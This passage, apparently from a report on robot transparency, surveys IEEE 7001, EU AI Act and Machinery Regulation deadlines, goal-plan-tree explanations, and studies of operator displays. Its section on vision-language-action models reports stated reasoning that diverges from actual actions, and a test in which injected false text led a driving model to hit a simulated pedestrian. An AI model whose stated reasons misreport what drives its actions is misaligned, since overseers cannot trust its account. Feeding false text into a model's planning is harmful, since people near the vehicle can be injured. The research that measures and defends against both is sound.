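The yes-or-no test establishes whether a feature exists, but not whether it helps anyone understand the robot better. Suppose two makers sell the same care robot, one with a clear leaflet about its behaviour and the other with 300 pages that no patient will finish. Both robots would pass a test for whether a manual is supplied.

The standard has some protection against this. Its definition of transparency requires information in a form meaningful to the recipient, and the draft recommends an international standard for writing user instructions. An assessor could fail the 300-page manual on those grounds, but she would have to judge how well patients understand it, and the draft gives her no score or experiment for this.

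Honesty is even harder to check by looking for a feature. In 2021 a "why" function was hard to build, so having one was a sign of serious effort. A maker can now connect a language model to the robot and get a fluent answer to every "why" and "what if" question. The assessor needs records from inside the robot to check whether the "why" answers are true, and to check the "what if" answers she has to put the robot in the situation described and see what it does.

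The order of the levels is also open to question. Winfield and colleagues present each level as more transparent than the one below, but they report no experiment in which users of a level 3 robot understood it better than users who had only a manual. They acknowledge that explanations can do harm, citing a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which tools for explaining a model made data scientists overconfident in it.

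Their replies concern the limits of the standard more generally. Their definitions had to cover everything from chatbots to driverless cars and still be precise enough for an assessor to decide whether a measure was present. More specific standards could make these definitions more exact. They also found it hard to decide how to measure compliance because they couldn't easily foresee what each group would want transparency for. The draft gives no detailed advice on how to build the features, but they consider its two clearly described processes a strength. They argue that an assessment is worth doing even when a system does badly, and perhaps especially then, because it exposes the gaps.

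These are good reasons to have the standard. Security auditors similarly check that a control such as encryption is present. But encryption protects a patient's records even if she doesn't understand it, whereas an explanation is useless to her unless she understands it.

The R5 experiment showed that people's understanding can be tested directly. But such a test would be more awkward as a standard than yes-or-no levels, because the result would depend on who took part, and a maker could choose bright volunteers. It may be best to keep the yes-or-no levels in the general standard and add tests with representative users to the standards for particular products, where it is clearer who the users are and what they need to know. For example, a standard for care robots could require that most residents in a trial can tell why the robot has stopped.

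### What European law requires

IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it compulsory. Two binding European Union laws, the AI Act of 2024 and the Machinery Regulation of 2023, partly overlap with it.

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or law enforcement, and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's capabilities, accuracy and limitations, so that the organisation using it can interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware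 of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is mainly about physical danger. Operators must be able to read a machine's indicators from where they control it. Before starting, the machine must give a sound or light signal and leave people time to get away, unless the operator can make sure that nobody is in the danger zone or the controls prevent it from starting while someone is there. With a few exceptions, such as hand-held tools, a machine needs an emergency stop that works in every operating mode.

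The regulation also requires machines that learn and act with some autonomy to tell operators, where relevant, what they are going to do and why, in a way the operators can understand. This resembles the "why" function in IEEE 7001, except that it concerns future actions and explicitly requires comprehension. The regulation does not specify a test for comprehension either. The control system must record data about safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, and an autonomous mobile machine must give its supervisor an accurate view of what it is doing and alert her to danger. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, written for factory managers, explains that machines must also identify the software they need to run safely and collect evidence of any intervention in it, authorised or not.

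Few of these duties apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (AI Act, Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
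| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated sound, images, video and text | Applies since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to older ones |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until then |
| High-risk rules for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
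| High-risk rules for AI in machinery | Moved out of the AI Act; equivalent rules due under the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

The 2006 directive is still the main safety law for most factory and service robots. It requires warnings and emergency stops, but does not require robots to explain their plans or record their safety decisions.

The last row of the table matters most for robots. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would have imposed overlapping duties on the same machine. The Omnibus resolved this by leaving such machines to the Machinery Regulation, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission must now supplement that regulation with requirements that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules, including those on logging, information and human oversight.

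The two fictional products would fall on different sides of this division. RoboTED is a toy, and AI in toys stays under the AI Act. The maker of a new talking bear must already ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This requirement is close to the first level for the public in IEEE 7001. If the bear counts as high-risk, its logging and oversight duties begin on 2 August 2028. But a maker who lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling the model without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

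nextVac's hospital cleaner would most likely count as machinery. Whether the future AI rules cover it depends largely on whether its AI is a safety component. A program that stops the brushes when it detects a foot clearly has a safety function. A program that only finds the quickest route does not, because the Omnibus excludes functions that merely optimise performance, though the program would still count if its failure could endanger somebody.

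Manufacturers have also asked for more time on the Machinery Regulation. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine-tool industry, argues that companies cannot manage two rounds of cybersecurity compliance. According to IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety services, the request would delay the rules on protection against tampering and part of those on control systems until 11 December 2027. The Omnibus amended other parts of the Machinery Regulation but did not change its starting date, and there is no sign that the Commission has granted the request.

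Sources disagree somewhat about how much the move to the Machinery Regulation changes. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the new law, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, is more cautious. It accepts that legislators meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but points out that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. This caution seems justified, since a duty to explain a decision can become much weaker when rewritten as a duty to supply instructions.

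Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets one of these standards can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IEEE 7001 is not a harmonised standard, so it gives a company no such presumption, even if its robot reaches the highest transparency level for every stakeholder group.

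## How an agent explains its actions

How much people can rely on a robot's answer to "why did you do that?" depends mostly on where the answer comes from. For a BDI agent, another program can look up the beliefs and goals behind an action and turn them into a sentence. Some trained networks now write out reasons before they act, but only experiments can show whether those reasons affect the action.

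### The goal-plan tree

To explain an action, a program needs a map of what else the agent could have done. A goal-plan tree is a map of this kind. The agent's main goal is at the top, the ways of achieving it are below, and single actions are at the ends of the branches. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee:

- Get coffee (choose one)
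  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Fetch own card, if the agent has one
      - Fetch a colleague's card, if one is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to the office, get a pod, get the coffee
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (do in order)
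    - Go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

The kitchen coffee is free but poor, Ann's is free and decent, and the shop's is good but expensive.

An action has a name, a precondition that must hold before the agent can do it, and a postcondition that holds afterwards. A goal has a name, a type and at least one branch below it, and each branch may have a condition. Two of the five types of goal require the agent to complete every branch, one in a fixed order and the other in any order. The other three require only one branch. In the first of these, the agent chooses freely among the branches whose conditions hold. In the second, it takes the first such branch in a set order. In the third, the conditions exclude one another, so only one branch can be open at a time.

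### Desires, beliefs and valuings

The answer to a "why" question is a set of explanatory factors, of which there are three kinds:

- A desire is a goal that the agent was pursuing, such as getting kitchen coffee.
- A belief is a condition that the agent took to be true or false, such as Ann being in her office.
- A valuing is a preference for one option over another, such as kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

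Winikoff uses these three because earlier research found that people explain their own choices in the same terms.

Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the explaining program starts at that action and moves up the tree.

The program first looks for desires among the goals above the action, which are getting a staff card, getting kitchen coffee and getting coffee. It skips any goal at which the agent had to choose one branch, because the chosen branch is more informative. For example, "I want kitchen coffee" already implies "I want coffee". This rules out getting a staff card and getting coffee, so the only desire left is to get kitchen coffee.

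Next, the program collects beliefs. It lists that the agent has its own card and that a staff card is available, because these conditions on the action and the branches above it had to hold. It would also list the preconditions of this action and any earlier actions, except those that the agent's own earlier steps brought about. For example, an agent that went to the shop to buy coffee does not give being at the shop as a reason for buying it. The program then checks each free choice for closed branches. Ann's absence closed the office branch, so the program lists her absence as the third belief.

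Finally, the program looks for open branches that the agent did not take. It finds two, the colleague's card and the shop, and each produces a valuing. The full answer therefore has six factors. In English it might be: "I wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, I had my own, Ann was out, I prefer my own card to a colleague's, and I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee."

The desire and the beliefs in this answer are faithful, because the agent used the same goal and conditions to choose its action. They would be faithful even if Ann had been at her desk all along, since it was the agent's belief that closed the branch. The valuings are less certain to be faithful, because the program infers them from the choice by treating any open branch the agent passed over as less preferred. If the agent had picked a card at random, the program would still report a preference. Designers can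 reduce this problem by writing explicit values into the tree, which Winikoff says is straightforward.

### "Why that instead of this?"

People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind, which researchers call the foil, and want to know why the agent didn't do that instead. Someone who asks about a staff card, for example, is unlikely to want to hear about Ann. A contrastive explanation answers this narrower question. Winikoff generates it by using the foil to filter the full answer.

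The program drops whatever applies equally to both options. A goal above both of them in the tree cannot explain why the agent chose one over the other, and neither can a condition on such a goal. There is one exception. The program keeps the reasons for the choice made at the closest goal the two options share, because that is where they part. If the question is "why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?", the closest shared goal is getting a staff card, and the filter works as follows:

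| Factor in the full answer | In the contrastive answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | No | Both cards serve this goal |
| Belief: a staff card is available | No | It is a condition on a goal above both cards |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | No | It belongs to the earlier choice between kinds of coffee |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | No | It belongs to the same earlier choice |
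| Belief: the agent has its own card | Yes | It is a condition on the chosen action alone |
| Valuing: own card over a colleague's | Yes | It decided between the two cards |

The answer is now "I have my own card, and I prefer it to a colleague's." For actions later in a sequence, the program also drops the preconditions of all earlier steps. Winikoff assumes that people ask about the first step that surprised them and so accept the steps before it.

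How much the filter removes depends on the foil. Under the same rules, the answer to "why did you fetch your card instead of going to the shop?" includes all six factors, because those two options diverge at the top of the tree. These include Ann's absence, even though it has nothing to do with the shop.

Often the person just asks "why?" and leaves the foil unstated. The program then finds every action that could have taken the place of the real one, works out the contrastive answer for each, and combines them. If E(X/f) is the set of factors that explain action X against foil f, the answer is the union over all valid foils:

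E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f)

Going to the shop is a valid foil, or alternative, to fetching the card, so in this example a plain "why?" gets the full answer. A robot can answer much more briefly if it lets people name the alternative.

### Testing the answers on people

Winikoff first measured how much shorter contrastive answers are than full ones. A program generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and up to five levels deep, and compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. The median contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer had more than about ten factors, so the difference in length increased as full answers got longer. The conditions in the trees were arbitrary, so this result is only about length.

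An online study tested whether the shorter answers were better. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. Software generated the explanations from a goal-plan tree, and a person put them into English. When the robot mixed the batter by hand, for example, the contrastive version was "I did this because I do not have a mixer." The full version added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and to make pancakes.

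Participants given contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than those given full ones. The contrastive group's median trust was 3.5 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. The full group's medians were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which machine. The contrastive median is higher either way. The statistical evidence is fairly strong for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and marginal for the drone (p = 0.042).

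Neither kind of explanation, however, produced significantly more trust than no explanation. The group that read none had medians of 3.33 and 3.5. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less convinced that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula in one, and the drone headed for a charging station in the other. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence.

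The study's design probably made explanations look less useful than they are. Every group first read a description of the situation, which often contained the reason for the agent's action. Participants already knew that the robot had no mixer and that the drone's battery was low, so the explanation repeated this or added obvious goals to it. An operator who can see only a motionless robot would learn more from an explanation. Some full explanations were also odd. The one for the drone delivering supplies mentioned a task to guide the responder, which may have confused people.

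When people saw both answers, they preferred the shorter, contrastive version in the first two pancake scenarios and the full version in the spatula and charging scenarios, and had no clear preference in the other two. The foil seems to explain much of this. In the spatula scenario, the software had contrasted flipping the pancake with tossing it in the air, so the robot answered only that it had a spatula. Anyone wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to hear that the first side was done, but the filter had removed that. The drone's contrastive answer likewise left out the low battery. Winikoff concludes that the foil must match what the person expected, and suggests letting people state the foil.

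The machines behaved sensibly in all six scenarios, so trusting them more was reasonable. The experiment doesn't show whether a short, clear reason would also increase trust in a robot that had made a mistake.

### An explainer inside the robot

A real robot needs the relevant information in one place before it can answer anything. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for this, aimed at places such as nuclear sites, where both workers and regulators need to trust the robot's decisions. The researchers had not yet built the system when they wrote the paper, which is dated October 2022 but went online in June 2026.

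The design centres on a "Central Executive", which consists of a BDI agent and an Explainer. The agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next. The Explainer stores sensor readings, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and which plan each event triggered. All information in the robot passes through the Central Executive, except that two components may communicate directly to avoid a bottleneck if they send it a copy. Without this rule, a component could act on information that the Explainer never received. Trained networks handle narrow tasks, such as recognising objects in camera images.

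The researchers' example is a wheeled rover that measures radiation among drums of nuclear waste. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. The operator asks why it went to C and not B. The Explainer can answer that the sensors indicated an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not hit obstacles. It could also show a picture of the supposed obstacle. This would be useful because an explanation based on the stored beliefs is the same whether the obstacle was a fallen drum or a shadow that a network misread, and the operator could tell which from the picture.

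The second kind of question is about something the rover has not done. A nuclear inspector asks, "why can't you go to waypoint X?" The Explainer passes the instruction to the agent as a dry run, in which the agent reasons about the instruction without acting on it and reports which condition blocks the plan. The rover can then say that X is closer to a drum than its rules allow. This resembles the "what would you do if...?" function in the IEEE standard, and it would let an inspector question the agent in simulation before anyone connects it to a real rover. Developers would probably have to modify existing agents to support dry runs.

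Luckcuck and colleagues leave the wording and detail of the answers to whoever builds the robot, since an operator in an emergency may need one sentence while a regulator needs a page. They advise designers to ask each group what it wants to know before building the Explainer.

### When a trained network writes the reasons

In many newer robots, a neural network also makes the decisions. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands or a path to drive. Some of these models first generate a few sentences describing the scene and the planned action, which researchers call a chain of thought. For example, a driving model might output that the car will stop because the light is red, and then produce a path in which the car stops.

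Those sentences may not give the actual reason for the stop, though it is natural to read them that way. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) warn that reasoning text can be functional without being faithful. It is functional if writing it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually chose the action.

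These models can write a sensible reason for a path without using that reason to choose it, partly because of how they are trained. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 50,000 driving situations. They showed the language model GPT-4.1 each scene and the path an expert driver had taken, and asked it to explain the path. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back only two. A model trained on this material learns to write good explanations and copy good paths, but nothing makes it use the explanation to find the path. If the car's speed and recent positions are enough to predict the path, the model can rely on those and still cite a traffic light in its explanation.

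The text and the action may also agree because both depend on the same image. A red light makes both the word "stop" and braking more likely, even if the word has no effect on the brakes. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A stronger test is to change the text, keep everything else the same and see what the robot does. If the text determines the path, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right.

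### Tests on driving models

Song and colleagues tried this on models they had trained. In simulated driving over three seconds, a model that reasoned first scored 92.4 out of 100, and one that never reasoned scored 92.6. When the researchers replaced the first model's written decision with an incompatible one from another scene, it still scored 92.2. A model with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.5, while one that had both but lacked the car's speed, past positions and route scored only 79.2. In another test, the researchers mirrored the car's recorded sideways movement, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model wrote correct reasons for one direction and steered in the other.

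Their models had clearly learned to continue the car's existing motion. The test made this easy because most cars keep doing much the same thing for three seconds, so the result doesn't show that every driving model drives without using the text it generates.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between models. It first measured how often a model's stated intention, such as slowing down, matched the speed it then commanded. ORION's intentions and speeds matched 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 often did much worse near obstacles, partly because it braked early and was already crawling while its stated intention was still to slow down. Judged by agreement alone, ORION's explanations would seem more trustworthy.

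Replacing the text reversed that impression, showing that ORION's text influences its driving, but not through its meaning. While ORION was driving on an empty road, the researchers gave it a passage it had once written before braking. The passage shortened the planned path at 82% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had practically the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

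Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the content of the text. Sentences about a pedestrian or a stopped car made it plan to slow down on an empty road, and an instruction to accelerate made it plan to go slightly faster. After about six seconds of simulated driving with the text about a stopped car, it had travelled 20 metres less than usual. As a control, the researchers fed each model its own text through the same procedure, which changed nothing. Alpamayo had learned to drive from real images and was working in an unfamiliar simulator, so it may have relied on the text more than it normally would. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat its effect sizes as upper limits.

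Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that Alpamayo's text affects its driving. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, they corrected mistakes in the model's text instead of inventing text. In one scene, the car was about to turn left, and its text gave the green light for traffic going straight as a reason to accelerate, although the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted text that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed to a stop. They then trained a second model to spot reasoning that was going wrong and steer it towards better wording. The share of correct reasoning, as judged by another AI model, rose from 76 to 90%, and the collision rate in 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3 to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, the fall in collisions was not statistically significant.

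### Tests on robot arms

An early test of robot arms, *Fast ECoT* (2025), interrupted the model's reasoning at various points, forced it to act, and measured how far that action was from the one it would have chosen after finishing. A large difference suggests that the remaining reasoning affects the action. The difference was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning, probably because its developers had started from an older model that acted without any.

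Karnik and colleagues repeated their correction experiment on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated arm. The correction again improved the model's reasoning, raising the accuracy of its statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69% to 90%. But the arm completed 78.9% of its tasks before the correction and 78.3% after. In a separate set of 100 trials per condition, it succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

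The researchers also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the text. Only 9% of stated intentions to grasp or release were followed by matching finger movement in the next steps. Another 15% were followed by the opposite movement, and the rest by almost none. The 9% figure makes the text look worse than it is, because about four in five passages mentioned grasping or releasing something, and an arm still travelling towards a bowl doesn't need to close its gripper yet. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the stated intention was to release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

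*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same model, seems at first to contradict this. The researchers gave the arm instructions that named the wrong object, and it nearly always failed when the model's reasoning was based on those instructions. When they replaced that reasoning with text the model had written for the correct instruction, the success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points but remained 38 points below normal.

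The difference probably lies in what other information the model had. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the camera image does not show which one the user wants. When the instruction was wrong, the right goal appeared only in the reasoning. In Karnik and colleagues' trials the instruction was correct, and the arm could succeed without its notes. So the same model's text may drive its actions in some situations but not in others, and a maker who tests faithfulness on a few tasks cannot assume that the result holds for the rest.

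*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) cautions that success on a single measure does not settle whether reasoning is faithful. Its method changes the text and, separately, removes from the scene an object that the reasoning had identified, to see whether the reasoning and path change.

### Making robots do what they write

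Some researchers try to make a robot's actions match its written plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, noticed that a robot's model could generate a correct plan to pick up the soup, but the robot would then grasp the cream cheese instead. In their method, the model proposes several sequences of movements for each step of its plan. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence, and a second AI model picks the one whose result best matches the written step. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. It also makes the text a cause of the movement, because the movement is chosen to match the text. The method depends on a good simulator and on the second model judging the results correctly.

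Foutter and colleagues built a critic model and used it to train a driving model. The critic checks whether the driving model's description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. With this training, 61% of the driving model's outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a model trained only to drive accurately, but its paths were slightly less accurate.

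The researchers then used an image generator to add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 road scenes. The model trained with the critic did best, but both its reasoning and its path responded properly in only five scenes (7.6%). Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6%. In one scene, the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. None of the models was trained on generated images, so the scores are weak evidence of how they would handle a real cyclist. But the results suggest that reasoning and action diverge most easily in rare, dangerous situations, when an operator would most want to rely on the text.

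A close link between text and action also creates a risk. Nguyen and colleagues put a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and gave Alpamayo 1.5 a false statement that the road was clear. The car had always stopped when it used its own reasoning, but with the false text it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane, it hit them in three of four. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the false text had no effect, apparently because the obstacle was prominent in the image. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that designers either catch false statements before they reach the part of the model that plans the path, or limit how far the text can influence decisions that affect safety.

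## What operators gain from seeing a robot's reasoning

A drone searching a hillside for a missing walker can do everything right and still be hard to supervise. Its operator has to notice when it is in trouble, predict what it will do next and decide whether to take over, often while busy with something else. Watching it act correctly doesn't help her much. If it turns away from a ridge, it may be avoiding fog or it may have lost its position, and by the time she can tell which from the result, it may be too late to step in.

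A faithful explanation would answer the operator's question, but she also has to read, understand and act on it while the drone keeps flying. Researchers have spent more than a decade testing whether operators perform better with such information.

### The situation awareness-based model

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In Endsley's 1995 theory, these three levels build on one another. For example, a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft, then works out what their formation means, and then judges how likely they are to attack.

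Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted this theory for the US Army Research Laboratory to cover operators who depend on an agent. Their model sorts the information an agent should display into three levels. The search drone could cover all of them in one short message:

| Level | What the display shows | The drone's message | What the operator can do with it |
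|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Searching the north slope." | Check that this is the slope she wanted |
| 2 | Reasoning, including the constraints the agent considered | "Skipping the south slope because fog would block the camera." | Send people to the south slope, or correct the drone if the fog has lifted |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | "Should finish in 12 minutes with 20 to 30% of the battery left." | Plan the next search, or call the drone back early |

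Chen and colleagues drew partly on the BDI framework, and a BDI agent already stores much of what their first two levels require. Unlike Endsley's levels, theirs need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, notes that nobody had tested this. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) later argued that agents that work as teammates need a wider model, in which information flows both ways.

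A display can show an agent's reasoning without words. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, vehicles that could reach a target sooner appear as larger icons on a map, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can then see at a glance why the agent didn't choose the closest vehicle.

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case, since an operator who learns that a robot is unreliable should trust it less. What matters is whether she follows it at the right times, which gives four main outcomes:

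| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is right | Hit | Miss |
| The agent is wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A display that only made people agree more often would increase hits, so it would look like a success if researchers counted only hits. Experiments therefore have to include bad advice and also report how often people correctly reject it.

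The model also predicts that an operator's workload will rise with the amount she has to read, although a display can offset some of this by calculating things for her, such as a plan's chance of success.

### Watching a robot with a live display

In the pilot experiment with R5, the small robot from the University of Bath, people understood the robot much better when they could see which of its drives was active. Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, extended this work to larger international samples online, to people who met the robot in person, and to a version that spoke its decisions aloud. Both the visual display and the speech significantly improved newcomers' understanding of the robot's abilities, intentions and purpose.

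Their understanding was still poor, and accuracy never exceeded 59% in any experiment. Wortham also put a simple bee-like cover on the robot. People understood the robot better with the cover on, possibly because they looked at it more closely, but the cover also distracted them from the display and made the display less useful. Whatever else is happening around an operator competes with her screen for her attention in the same way.

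The Bath participants were curious onlookers with no task. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) gave 45 students the role of a soldier who monitors a simulated ground vehicle and reports on it to the squad. One group saw only the vehicle's status. A second also saw its reasoning about which areas would help or hinder it, and a third saw all of this plus its projected status and the uncertainty. The researchers found no significant difference in workload or in how well the groups answered questions about the situation. Trust increased during the experiment only in the second group. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

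According to Bhaskara, Selkowitz and colleagues found a benefit in 2016 when they tested displays for the same vehicle. They paused the simulation whenever the vehicle met an obstacle and asked people about its status, its reasoning and what would happen next. People answered the status questions about equally well with all the displays. Those who saw predicted outcomes did better on the other two kinds of question than those who saw only status and reasoning. People whose display also showed uncertainty did not do significantly better than any other group.

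### Deciding whether to follow advice

Most later experiments have given the operator a decision to make. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed a preferred plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or coverage, in text and in a wheel-shaped diagram. The most detailed also showed what the agent was unsure about, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

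The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Bhaskara's review gives the results, from which the figures for the barest display follow:

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

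Showing the agent's reasons helped people decide correctly both when its plan was right and when it was wrong. Showing its uncertainty helped them reject wrong plans but made little difference when the agent was right. Neither addition slowed people down or increased their workload, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had predicted.

This experiment contributed greatly to the impression that transparency has benefits and no drawbacks, but it has two limitations. Each participant saw only three wrong plans per display, so one decision changed their rejection rate by 33 percentage points. The supporting information was also always accurate, even when the plan was wrong, which a real robot can't guarantee.

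Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since used a task in which the display can be wrong. Participants choose one of two vehicles for a mission by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. Each factor has a percentage weight, and conditions along the route, such as rain or traffic, change the scores. A program recommends one vehicle, but it is wrong on nearly one mission in five because it leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect. The fullest display makes these errors visible. For example, if the program leaves out rain, its bar chart has no rain symbol, and a careful participant can notice the omission by checking the map.

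In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) used this task to separate the effect of the information from that of the advice. They divided 142 students into three groups. The first got no extra information, the second saw the program's final scores as bars, and the third saw the bars and how the program had calculated each score. Everyone did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without.

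Averaged over all three groups, people chose correctly on 85% of missions without a recommendation and 89% with one. When people had a recommendation, those with extra information chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than those without it. When people had no recommendation, the extra information made no significant difference.

The researchers had expected the opposite, because people who must decide for themselves have more reason to study the data. There was a slight sign of this, since students correctly judged whether the displayed information was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. But a one-point difference has little practical importance. The main contrast is also uncertain, because a direct test of whether the benefit of information depended on the recommendation was not significant.

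Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores, and 15.7 seconds with the scores and the calculations. The display with the calculations also had a lower workload rating than the one with final scores alone. Showing the calculations probably saved people from reconstructing them, so a display with more information can be easier to use.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

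If operators differ in what they need, an obvious solution is to let them choose their display. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) reasoned that people who ask for information are more likely to read it carefully. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, each student did 50 missions with a basic display, 50 with a full one and 50 with a choice between them.

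Students chose the full display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it caused no delay. About one in five never chose it. In the first experiment, they tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder. But they did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not improve accuracy over either fixed display, and in the first experiment it was associated with higher workload.

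Losing a bonus is a milder threat than crashing a drone, and professional operators may choose more wisely. Still, a designer who puts the robot's reasoning behind a button can't assume the operator will press it when the stakes are highest.

The full display helped less in these experiments than in the laboratory's earlier ones. In the first experiment, it increased acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92%, but students were no better overall at telling good advice from bad. In the second, they were better with the display only late in the session, after practice. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled results from six of their laboratory's experiments on this task.

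They used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from her general tendency to agree. If H is the proportion of correct advice she accepts, F is the proportion of wrong advice she accepts, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then the usual formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that an operator is better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and a more negative c means that she is more inclined to accept advice of either kind. Suppose an operator with a basic display accepts 88% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.43 and a c of −0.46. If a fuller display raises her acceptance of correct advice to 92% and doesn't change her acceptance of wrong advice, d′ rises to 1.66 and c falls to −0.58, so she discriminates better and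 also agrees more. If her acceptance of wrong advice had also risen, to 49%, d′ would still be 1.43, and the display would only have made her more inclined to agree.

The pooled results resemble the middle case. With fuller displays, people accepted more correct advice, had a higher d′, made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. But they also leaned further towards agreeing, and they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, which is when an operator most needs to step in.

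### What the reviews found

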